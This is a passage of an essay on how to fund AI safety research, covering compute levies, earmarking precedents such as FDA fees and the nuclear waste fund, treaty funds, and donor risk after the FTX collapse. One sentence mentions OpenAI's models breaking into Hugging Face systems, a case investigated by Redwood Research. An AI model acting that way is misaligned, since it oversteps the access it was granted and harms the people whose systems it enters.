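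The fuel tax also shows the danger of charging a fixed amount per unit. Congress last raised the tax in 1993, and it does not rise with prices. The fund has been short of money since 2008, and Congress has added more than $250 billion to it, mostly from general taxation. A fixed dollar charge per AI chip could likewise fall behind as chips became more expensive and more powerful, while a percentage charge would rise with their price.

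### Who would pay in the current proposals

Jones ended a 2025 paper on how much to spend to reduce extinction risk by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, and use the revenue for safety research. The paper does not specify a tax rate or who would control the money. In an interview with Gilson, Jones described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing. A tax suits that problem because every laboratory in the countries that charge it has to pay, so none of them falls behind the others by paying.

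Proposals to tax AI have since multiplied, but few are about safety research. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who pays, from data centre operators and chip importers to employers who replace workers. The purposes include raising general revenue, making data centres cover the costs they impose on their neighbours, and discouraging layoffs. The four questions apply to some of the recent measures as follows.

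| Measure | Who pays | Who controls the money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU tax raised by Jones | Buyers of GPUs | Not specified | Safety research |
| California ballot proposal | Frontier AI companies, up to 0.5% of their revenue from California | A new state commission, through a dedicated fund | Running the commission |
| New York law | Large frontier developers, in proportional shares | The state department that assesses them | The cost of administering the law |
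| Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund | Large AI companies, once, in shares | Seven commissioners | Cash payments to the public, health care, education and housing |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | AI companies | Not settled, with guidance from workers, experts and industry | Mainly worker training |

New York has already enacted a charge, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure and paid its share of the charge. A developer that does not pay can face a penalty equal to the amount it owes, and failing to file costs a further $1,000 a day. The state can charge only what it costs to administer the law, so the charge does not fund research, but it also creates no surplus that a governor could divert.

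The California proposal could raise more money. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), from the California Legislative Analyst's Office, estimates that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. If the regulated companies earned $20 billion a year from California, the maximum assessment would raise $100 million. The proposal reserves the fund for administering the measure, so the commission could not spend a surplus on research grants unless a sentence were added making safety research a permitted purpose.

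The federal proposals deal mostly with jobs and living standards. *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes an annual payout of 5 percent of the value of Sanders's fund, and the Office of Senator Kelly wants industry money for apprenticeships and college programmes. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, describes a third bill that would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and spend the proceeds on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs*, reports that even the tax Anthropic proposed in June was meant for people who lose their jobs. This focus is politically understandable because laid-off workers vote, and a levy for safety research would have to compete with support for them for the same companies' money.

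In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons for taxing AI. One is to pay for oversight, because monitoring, auditing and expert staff need steady funding that governments have trouble finding. They also note that Congress can pass tax legislation by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes. But a later Congress can shrink or repeal the levy the same way.

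### A 1 percent levy on compute

Suppose a law charged every large AI company 1 percent of what it spends on compute, whether it buys the chips or rents them. On Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's compute spending, the levy on that one company would have come to

1% × $433 million = $4.3 million in 2023

1% × $40 billion = $400 million in 2026

The second figure matches the estimate of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025. The law might give 60 percent ($240 million) to researchers outside the companies, 25 percent ($100 million) to chips for them to use and 15 percent ($60 million) to training.

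A levy at this rate would hardly slow the company down. If its budget is fixed, a levy at rate r leaves it with 1 / (1 + r) of the compute it would have had. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending, it catches up after

ln(1 + r) / ln 4 years

| Rate | Raised from a company with $40 billion to spend | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4 billion | 3 days |
| 10% | $3.6 billion | 25 days |
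| 50% | $13.3 billion | 107 days |

So a low rate can raise money, but a tax meant to slow AI development would have to be very high. The table leaves out how companies would respond. At 50 percent, many would move their chips abroad, and investors might put in less money.

The fund's income would also rise and fall with the industry. If compute spending halved in a downturn, so would the fund's income, even if its researchers were halfway through three-year projects. Holding a year's income in reserve would help, but a large reserve could tempt a government to take the money.

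### What to tax

A tax on chip sales leaves gaps, though it sounds simpler than one on all compute spending. Chips installed before the tax began would not be taxed, which favours the companies that already own the most. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so the law would have to assign a value to chips it never buys at a market price. A tariff would miss chips in foreign data centres because they are never imported. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may "shop" for low-tax jurisdictions and move their computing offshore.

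Profits are a poor base for a levy for now. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax. AI companies are more likely to have revenue than profit, but a company can spend billions on research before it has much revenue.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a tax on tokens, charged when a customer buys AI services. A country could then tax AI where people use it, even if the model runs elsewhere. To enforce the tax, auditors would first check token counts from outside the system. They could then apply standard rates, and finally inspect the systems from within. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge unsolved technical problems at each stage.

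For safety purposes, the larger drawback of a token tax is that it would not cover training runs and internal experiments, which have no customers. A company would therefore pay nothing on its capability research, and serving customers would become more expensive relative to research. Many advocates of safety research want the opposite. Irwin and colleagues concede that a tax on computing operations may be preferable.

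Gan's economic model gives some support for including research. It measures the loss of services to customers when more compute goes to safety. In the baseline, taking that compute from customers reduces those services less than taking it from capability research, if customers can use all the chips that become free once the most capable models are finished. The reverse is true when research takes more than about 64 percent of a laboratory's compute. Gan puts Anthropic above that threshold based on a figure of 73 percent, but that figure covers more than research, so the company may be below it.

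A levy on all compute covers both research and customer service, so no one has to determine which chips were used for which. A law could instead charge more for research, but companies would then have a reason to relabel their research. At a rate of 1 percent, the extra precision is probably not worth the disputes.

### Lottery money and school budgets

Because money is fungible, a government with a levy in place can cut what it was already spending on the same purpose. Many American states reserve their lottery profits for schools, and critics have long suspected that legislatures take the same amount out of the ordinary school budget.

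In 2007, the economists William Evans and Ping Zhang compared school spending across states and years as lottery profits changed. They found that each dollar of lottery profits reserved for schools raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. The other 30 to 50 cents in effect replaced money that states would have spent on schools anyway.

The 50 to 70 cents is more than the critics expected. Schools receive about a third of states' general fund spending, so an ordinary extra dollar of state income would probably add less than 50 cents to school budgets. Earmarking the money seems to have helped, though school spending still rose by less than the lottery promised. School budgets are also large, visible and popular. A government could replace its AI safety spending with levy money far less noticeably, so the 50 to 70 cents may be too optimistic an estimate for an AI safety levy.

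### The condition on drug-review fees

Congress anticipated this problem in 1992, when it let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviewing new medicines. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Drug companies accepted the fees because they wanted faster decisions, but they did not want Congress to withdraw its own money while they paid.

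The law therefore contains two conditions, each with a floor based on spending in 1997 and adjusted for inflation. The FDA must refund a year's fees if the ordinary money Congress gives it for salaries and expenses falls below the first floor. It may spend the fees on drug review only if it also spends enough ordinary money on that work to meet the second floor, with a tolerance of a few percent. These *maintenance-of-funding* conditions make it expensive to replace ordinary money with fees, because a Congress that saved a few million dollars by going below the floor could cost the agency hundreds of millions in fees.

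The conditions have mostly worked for drug review, but to the detriment of other parts of the FDA. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the share of the agency's funding left for its other activities had shrunk. Those activities, such as inspecting food factories, had no guaranteed minimum funding.

A similar condition for medical devices was less successful. Congress introduced device fees in 2002 but appropriated too little to meet it in each of the first two years. The fee programme was due to end as a result, but in 2005 Congress loosened the condition and forgave the shortfall. A legislature can usually rewrite a funding rule it has broken, especially when everyone involved wants the funding to continue.

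Copying the FDA's refund rule could backfire for AI. Britain might, for example, raise £100 million a year for safety research from a levy that lapsed if ministers cut the AI Security Institute's planned £60 million. AI companies could then escape the levy by persuading ministers to make a small cut. Drug companies have no such incentive, because they want the reviews their fees pay for.

A better rule would keep charging the companies and punish the government that broke the condition. For example, the Treasury could automatically have to pay the shortfall into the research fund from general revenue. There could still be disputes about what counts toward the £60 million floor, since a government could include police work on AI-generated fraud.

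### Forty billion dollars for nuclear waste

Money can also arrive as planned and then go unspent. Under a law passed in 1982, American nuclear power companies paid the government a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of electricity they sold. In return, the Department of Energy was to start taking away their used fuel by January 1998, but it still has not opened a site for it.

The Nuclear Waste Fund contains more than $40 billion. The companies paid about $750 million a year into it, and interest has added much of the rest. But the Department of Energy cannot spend the money unless Congress appropriates it.

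Federal budget rules made Congress reluctant to spend money from the Nuclear Waste Fund. The fees paid into it automatically counted as income and made the deficit look smaller, while spending from the fund counted against the annual limits on ordinary programmes. The waste site therefore competed with other energy projects for money, even though electricity customers had already paid for the site. The project also faced political opposition in Nevada, where the government planned to bury the waste under Yucca Mountain. The Obama administration moved to abandon the site in 2010.

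The power companies sued and have won more than $10 billion in damages so far. Taxpayers cover the damages from a separate account because a court barred the government from paying them out of the Waste Fund. In 2013 another court ordered the department to propose cutting the fee to zero, since it had no workable plan to provide the service it was charging for. The companies stopped paying in May 2014. A government commission had recommended in 2012 that a new federal corporation run the programme with direct access to the fees, but Congress has not set one up.

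An AI levy could avoid part of this problem if the same law made the money available to the research body "without further appropriation", a standard phrase in American statutes. São Paulo's research foundation has similar protection because the state must transfer the foundation's share every month. It would also help to let companies reclaim any levy income the fund had not committed within, say, three years, which would give the fund's managers a strong reason to spend it. The deadline should be long enough for researchers to plan, since managers might otherwise spend the money badly.

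### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

After the financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010 to regulate mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, and kept almost no role for itself in releasing the bureau's money. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, whose income comes largely from its investments. The law let the director request whatever was reasonably necessary, up to 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs.

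Lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that only Congress may appropriate money. In May 2024 the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that a law naming the source and purpose of the money was enough and that Congress did not have to vote on the amount again each year. The ruling is encouraging for a safety research fund, which could use similar wording.

The bureau lost much of its protection within about a year, without the court changing its mind. In July 2025 Congress reduced the maximum from 12 to 6.5 percent in a budget reconciliation bill. The 2025 maximum had been about $823 million, so the new percentage was worth roughly

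$823 million × 6.5 / 12 = $446 million

Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, had already told the Federal Reserve in February 2025 that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. The administration also tried to dismiss most of the staff, which set off a long court fight. In November the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not draw any money while the Federal Reserve was making losses, because the law funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "earnings". A federal judge rejected that argument in December, and Vought requested funds again in January 2026.

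The CFPB was well protected if Congress failed to fund it, but poorly protected if its director did not want the money, because the director had to request it. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, the president has been able to dismiss the director at will. A research fund could drop the request and receive its money every quarter unless a majority of a board voted to return it. Board members with staggered terms, chosen by several institutions, would be harder to replace all at once. Even then, Congress could cut the percentage by a simple majority in both houses if the president signed the bill.

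### Britain's gambling levy

Until recently, gambling companies in Britain chose how much to give for research, education and treatment of gambling harm. The regulator required them to contribute but set no amount, and some gave token sums. Most of the money went through a charity, GambleAware.

Many researchers thought this gave the industry too much influence. A company that disliked a line of research could give less the next year, and everyone who depended on the money knew it. Researchers also worried that it favoured studies of individual addicts over studies of gambling products. In 2022 NHS England, which runs the health service there, announced that its gambling clinics would stop taking voluntary contributions from the industry.

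A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win, and online companies pay the highest rates. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, divided as follows:

| Purpose | Share | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, led by the NHS | 50% | £50 million |
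| Prevention | 30% | £30 million |
| Research | 20% | £20 million |

UK Research and Innovation handles the research share. The industry still pays for the research, but no company can reward or punish a researcher by changing its contribution. The fixed share also keeps the research budget from being spent on treatment, where patients are waiting.

The rule is recent and would be easier to change than a share written into an act. The split comes from the government's policy on the levy, so a minister who wanted more money for clinics could revisit it. The industry can also still lobby over the rate, the split and what counts as research.

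The case for this kind of separation is stronger for AI safety research than it was for gambling research. AI companies employ many of the field's researchers, support outside projects and decide who may study their unreleased models. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a company's model may depend on that company for the next grant. A compulsory levy would end this financial dependence, but researchers would still need the company's permission to study its unreleased models, so the law would also need to give the fund's researchers access. The fixed research share could also help, because without it a fund for both monitoring and research would probably spend more and more of its money on monitoring, since incidents need an immediate response.

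### Calls for a global fund

A national levy also doesn't apply to companies in other countries. Leading Chinese and Western scientists have called for broader funding through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023. At the first meeting, participants asked developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governments to fund outside research in at least the same proportion. In Venice in September 2024, participants proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies.

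The funds would support research independent of the developers, including ways for countries to check each other's claims about AI. They were meant to grow to a significant fraction of what the world spends on AI research and development. The statement did not assign a share to any country or give anyone the power to collect it, so the first of the four choices is still open. The emphasis on verification is sensible because Chinese and American officials could both see a benefit in it even if they distrusted each other's safety research.

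Proposals for AI treaties deal more with restricting development than with funding research. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier ideas, such as coordinated pauses, a multinational AI consortium and a worldwide cap on compute, and recommends a conditional safety treaty. An open letter from October 2023 came closer to a funding clause by calling for a treaty with a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, whose member states share its costs according to national income. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, has no research fund.

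The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines a 2029 agreement between the United States and China to avoid a reckless race. Countries would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and monitor everyone's use of compute. The outline of the deal contains no shared research fund. The agreement would probably still help safety researchers greatly by giving them more time and access to work that companies now keep secret. One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but has no decision procedures. Adding a fund would quickly expose that gap, because somebody would have to decide which country's laboratories got the money.

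### How the ozone fund shares the bill

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has one of the most successful treaty funds. Developing countries did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover their extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and large countries such as China and India then joined the protocol.

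Its design answers each of the four choices:

- **Who pays:** Developed countries, in shares based on the United Nations scale, which mostly reflects national income. No country pays more than 22 percent.
- **Which account:** A separate fund, which the parties replenish every three years after experts estimate what the phase-out will cost. They agreed on $540 million for 2021 to 2023 and $965 million for 2024 to 2026.
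- **Who releases it:** An executive committee with seven members from developed and seven from developing countries. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most members of each group.
- **How to divide it:** By project, according to the agreed extra cost of complying with the treaty.

Replenishing the fund every three years lets its size be adjusted as needs change. When the parties added a new group of chemicals, experts could include the cost in the next estimate. But donors can also bargain the amount down at each replenishment, much as a parliament can in an annual budget.

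An AI fund could copy the committee more easily than the shares, because national income is a poor measure of who creates AI risk. If the United States and China split the cost by AI compute, the United States would pay about 90 percent, since Parrack estimates that it has nine times as much as China. That would be $900 million of a $1 billion annual fund, and one hostile president could nearly close the fund. A limit of 22 percent would reduce the American share to $220 million, but countries with far less compute would have to pay the other $680 million.

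The ozone fund is also small. Its $965 million over three years comes to about $322 million a year, less than a 1 percent levy on Anthropic's compute alone would raise. A 22 percent share is about $71 million a year. Governments may pay reliably partly because the sums are too small to fight over.

### When a state stops paying

Donors have paid more than 90 percent of what they owed the ozone fund since 1991, but some went years without paying. Russia and other former Soviet states ran up much of the early debt after their economies collapsed. The fund's officials can publish a list of debtors and keep asking for payment, but they cannot seize a country's assets.

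The treaty gives donors some reason to keep paying, because a donor that stops puts at risk the reductions it wanted from other countries. Article 5 recognises that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the promised finance. A country that has done all it can may notify the other parties that it cannot comply because the money has not come. The parties must then decide what to do, and in the meantime they may not start non-compliance proceedings against it.

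The same bargain would be dangerous in an AI treaty. If China could suspend inspections of its data centres whenever the United States was late with a payment, a budget dispute in Congress might end the only check on an AI race. Countries could limit the damage by making research cooperation, but not inspections, conditional on payment. But withholding safety findings from a country that has not paid could make its models more dangerous to everyone.

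Other organisations take away a debtor's vote. Under the United Nations Charter, a country that owes two full years of contributions normally loses its vote in the General Assembly. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, has a similar rule. The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after the agency admitted Palestine, and lost its vote in 2013. It rejoined in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $600 million of arrears, partly because American officials worried that China was shaping the agency's standards on AI. The next administration evidently did not value the vote, because in 2025 President Trump announced that the country would leave again at the end of 2026.

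A country can also leave an international organization without paying what it owes. When the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, it owed about $260 million in contributions for the previous two years.

Courts are more effective at making states pay if the states accept their authority in advance. EU countries collect customs duties and must pass most of the money to the EU budget. In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain had failed to collect enough duty on cheap Chinese clothing and shoes. Britain had left the EU by then, but it had agreed to let the court decide such older cases, and it paid more than £2 billion. Neither the United States nor China is likely to give a foreign court that power over its AI industry.

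Payment in advance is more realistic. The ozone fund accepts promissory notes, which are written promises to pay on a set schedule or on demand, but cash would be safer because a government might change its mind. If the parties to an AI treaty each deposited three years of contributions before the inspections began, a country that quit after the first year would leave two years of research money behind. The fund's officials could use that time to finish projects and look for other donors.

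## Donations, foundations and endowments

Levies and treaty funds for AI safety are still proposals, so researchers outside the AI companies and government institutes depend mostly on private donors. A donor can act faster than a government but can stop giving at any time. Most large donors in this field owe much of their wealth to AI companies.

### A handful of donors

Coefficient Giving supplied most of the donor money in 2025 and may supply more than half in 2026. These estimates, from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, may be too low because they rely partly on published grants. Since 2014, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes, including global health and animal welfare (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

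Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world decide where AI safety grants go. If 45 people handled the $1.8 billion projected for 2026, each would direct $40 million on average.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another well-known source, has no large reserve of its own. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put that year's grants at $34.92 million and listed further projects for other donors to support. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. The lower figure would be a cut of more than 40 percent, and applicants could not know how much to plan for.

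The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had $167 billion on paper at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes these figures from a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. The foundation started the year with about $14 million on hand and granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 0.02 percent of its year-end assets.

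The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese article, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. The approved grants equal about 0.9 percent of its assets a year. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 percent a year, which here would be more than $8 billion, but the foundation has no such minimum because it is a public charity.

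Only part of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for safety. "AI resilience" is one of three programmes on its website, and a single round of life-science grants came to more than $125 million, according to *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). In October 2025 the foundation promised an initial $25 billion for health and AI resilience, but it set no deadline and did not specify how much each would get.

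Anthropic's owners could soon give even more. The company listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Their pledges do not include a specific share for AI safety and do not appear to be legally binding.

Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, describes the fund as a company that Anthropic will wholly own. Anthropic says its safety research will continue inside the main business and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, so independent safety researchers may get little money from it.

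### If AI shares fall

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, predicted that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reported that this depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. OpenAI has not yet done so, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A charity that hires now in expectation of those gifts could face a shortfall if the share price falls before then.

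Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, asked people in the field how likely a crash was. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) defines a crash as a fall of about 80 percent in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. One respondent reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent and thought it might be higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, as well as the companies' staff and the OpenAI Foundation, are heavily exposed to AI.

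The damage would depend on how much of the donors' wealth is in AI companies. The table assumes that AI company shares fall by 80 percent, other investments keep their value, and donors keep giving the same fraction of their wealth.

| Share of donors' wealth in AI companies | Fall in giving | What remains of $1.8 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | $1.44 billion |
| 50% | 40% | $1.08 billion |
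| 75% | 60% | $0.72 billion |
| 90% | 72% | $0.50 billion |

Even in the last row, the field's budget would only fall to about its 2025 level. But by then its organisations would have hired people and signed leases for a budget more than three times as large. Other investments might fall too. Chen heard that some Anthropic employees expect an AI slowdown to bring down the whole economy.

Another respondent suggested that a crash might be fine, because money for AI safety would be much less useful then. If shares fell because AI had stopped improving, dangerous systems would arrive later, giving researchers more time. On this view, it makes sense for a safety donor to own AI shares, since they pay best when AI is advancing fastest and the research is most urgent.

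The argument fails if the shares fall while AI keeps advancing. Price competition could wipe out the companies' profits without making their models weaker. Chen gives the example of a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system. Safety research would then be as urgent as before, but there would be much less money to pay for it. So a donor who holds AI shares as a hedge against fast progress is protected only if the companies in the portfolio profit from that progress.

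### Critics paid from AI shares

A donor who owns part of an AI company has a financial interest in what researchers say about it. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleged in September that Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass argues that METR and other evaluators depend on this wealth and therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic.

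METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has publicly criticised its risk reports, so Bass goes too far in calling the evaluator part of Anthropic's payroll. A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes the private gain, but a higher share price would still leave a nonprofit holding the stake with more to give away.

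Influence is probably greatest over which projects get funded. A foundation with billions in Anthropic shares might pay for tests of Anthropic's models but hesitate to fund a campaign to ban the next generation of them, and outsiders would not see the rejected application. Applicants may also censor themselves. A contributor to *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum discussion, recalls being reluctant to insult the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried even after his company collapsed, in case he became powerful again.

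The conflict can also favour criticism of a rival. Coefficient supports the safety group Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Even if Redwood's findings are sound, OpenAI could point out that Coefficient has ties to Anthropic.

The overlap is more direct at the OpenAI Foundation. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, only two of the foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board. The foundation can still pay for useful safety research, but it is unlikely to fund somebody trying to prove that OpenAI should stop a training run.

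Selling the shares would remove most of the conflict of interest and much of the risk from a crash. A donor unwilling to sell could at least publish the holdings and let people with no stake in AI companies choose the grants.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. It aimed to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. The fund reported $132 million in grants and investments at the end of June, and by September it put its commitments at more than $160 million. Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, counts $132 million in grants, including about $32 million for AI safety.

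On 10 November 2022 the fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' deposits as his own, and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison. No full public account shows how much of the $160 million reached the grantees.

The fund had no money for grants it had promised but not yet paid. Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because American bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover certain gifts made in the two years before a bankruptcy. If the donor was insolvent or acting fraudulently, a charity may have to repay a gift even if it knew nothing of the fraud, because it gave nothing of equal value in exchange.

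- The Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.
- Effective Ventures, a group of charities in the effective altruism movement, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.
- The bankruptcy estate went to court for records of $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, another research group.

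A charity that had already spent its grant on salaries could face a claim for money it no longer had. Cautious charities held on to what was left, so even grants paid in full stopped supporting research.

Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, invited stranded grantees to apply for replacement money. It also paused most new commitments to related causes while it worked out how much it could afford to give. Moskovitz's fortune came mostly from shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, and those shares lost nearly two thirds of their value that year. The two main donors became poorer at the same time even though they had made their money in different industries.

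Meta's share price recovered, and the AI safety field kept growing. Another fall in share prices could do more harm to the field, because the donors who might replace the lost funding now hold many of the same AI shares as those who would stop giving.

### Grants paid in advance

A multi-year grant secures only the money that the donor has already paid to the research group. In September 2025, Coefficient recommended $28.7 million over three years for the safety research group FAR.AI, according to Longterm Wiki. If a donor paid such a grant in equal yearly parts and went bankrupt after the first, the group would be left without the remaining $19.1 million.

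Paying everything on the first day removes that risk but leaves the donor little power to stop work that is going badly. As a compromise, the donor could sell enough shares to cover all three years and give the money to a separate charity, which could pay the group each year unless outside reviewers found that the work had failed. This would protect the funding if the donor's wealth fell, but not if the donor had committed a fraud like FTX's, because a bankruptcy trustee could reclaim money from the charity too.

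Reserves help with any interruption in funding. Suppose a group spends $10 million a year, one donor provides $7 million of it, and the group has $15 million in the bank. If that donor leaves, the reserve can fill the gap for a little over two years. But donors often dislike seeing a charity with so much unspent money and give to a needier one instead, so a group that saves prudently may lose donations. Donors could avoid this by agreeing on a target, such as 18 months of spending, and ignoring reserves below it when they compare applicants.

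Having several donors protects a budget only if their fortunes don't all fall together. Five donors might each pay a fifth of a budget and each have a 10 percent chance of dropping out in a given year. If their risks are independent, the chance that all five leave in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If their wealth is all in the same shares, it could be close to 1 in 10.

Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share the cost of projects, lets funders leave at any time and requires no advance commitment. These terms probably attract donors who would otherwise stay away, but they give a research group no assurance of funding for next year. To offer some assurance, a pooled fund would have to collect several years of money before announcing any grants.

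### Gifts with legal restrictions

A charity that accepts money for a stated purpose normally must use it for that purpose. In the United States, the state attorney general can enforce the restriction, and changing it usually requires the donor's consent or a court order. The donor often cannot sue to enforce it unless the gift agreement grants that right.

The donor's restriction on the Buck Trust in California survived a court challenge. Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil company shares worth around $10 million to help people in Marin County. Shell bought the company a few years later, and the gift grew to more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the trust, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer places nearby, since Marin was one of the richest counties in the country. The foundation gave up the case in 1986 and resigned as trustee, and the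 money stayed in Marin.

Anthropic shares have risen in much the same way, and if a donor gave shares restricted to AI safety, the restriction could probably withstand a similar attempt to redirect the gain. The Buck case also shows the drawback of such a restriction, which would keep the surplus in safety research if the field one day had more money than good projects.

Loose wording makes it easier for a recipient to spend a gift on something else. In 1961 the Robertson family gave Princeton University $35 million to prepare graduate students for government careers. Four decades later the family sued, arguing that few graduates took such jobs and that the university was spending the money on other things. Princeton appointed four of the seven trustees who controlled the fund, so the family could never outvote it. In the 2008 settlement Princeton kept most of an endowment worth hundreds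 of millions, but agreed to cover $40 million of legal costs and pay $50 million to a new foundation for the original purpose. A donor funding alignment research would do well to define it in the gift agreement and give the university less than a majority of the votes on how the money is spent.

Many Anthropic employees are giving shares through donor-advised funds, which place a weaker restriction on the money. These are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. The company matches the gifts and works with the funds' providers. Employees cannot take back shares once they are in an account, but they can leave the money there for years or recommend a charity unrelated to AI safety, such as an animal shelter.

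### What an endowment costs

An endowment is a fund that spends only a small part of its value each year and invests the rest. If it pays out 4 percent, then

$100 million / 0.04 = $2.5 billion

is what it needs to provide $100 million a year. The whole $1.8 billion that donors may give in 2026 would need $45 billion. Both amounts would fit within the Anthropic co-founders' pledges at the listing price.

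The 4 percent works because an endowment that earns 6 percent while prices rise by 2 percent can spend the difference without shrinking in real terms. But research costs may rise faster than ordinary prices, especially if experiments on larger models need more compute. For a fund that earns r a year and whose costs grow by g, the required endowment is

first year's spending / (r − g)

If an endowment earns 6 percent a year and research costs grow by 5 percent, it needs $10 billion to fund $100 million of research a year, rising with costs, forever. If costs grow by 6 percent or more, no endowment is large enough to do this.

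The endowment's holdings matter just as much. If the $2.5 billion were entirely in AI shares, an 80 percent fall in those shares would leave $500 million, enough for $20 million a year. If only a tenth were in AI shares and the rest were unaffected, the fund would still support $92 million a year. An ordinary American index fund is less safe than it looks, because AI companies and their suppliers make up a large part of it.

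Selling AI shares early has meant missing large gains. The FTX estate sold its stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion in 2024. The same shares would have been worth tens of billions at the November 2026 listing price. The trustees of a safety foundation that sold in 2024 would have regretted it, even if diversifying was the right decision given what anyone knew at the time.

### Spending the money now

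An endowment is a poor choice if the important years for AI safety are close. The table shows how much $2.5 billion could provide each year, in constant prices, if it earns 4 percent above inflation and the donor spends it down to zero.

| How long the money lasts | Spending a year |
|---|---|
| Forever | $100 million |
| 20 years | $184 million |
| 10 years | $308 million |
| 5 years | $562 million |

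If a donor expects AI's future to be decided within five years, choosing the permanent endowment means giving up more than four fifths of the research they could fund in that time. Early work also does better in Gan's model. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026) argues that a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it cannot buy in 2028. Its examples are mainly political, such as supporting candidates before positions harden, but training researchers also takes years, so it has to start early.

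In the forum discussion on unfinished funding questions, one participant defends saving with the economist Philip Trammell's argument that we are unlikely to live in the most important time in history, so it makes sense to keep money until that time comes. The participant thinks this advice would have preserved much of the FTX money. That seems wrong, because the money came from customers' deposits, and a trustee can recover savings more easily than salaries a charity has already paid.

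How much to save depends largely on how fast the opportunity is disappearing. Suppose saved money grows by 4 percent a year, and each year there is a chance p that the decisive period ends and later spending achieves nothing. Waiting a year is worth it only if

1.04 × (1 − p) > 1

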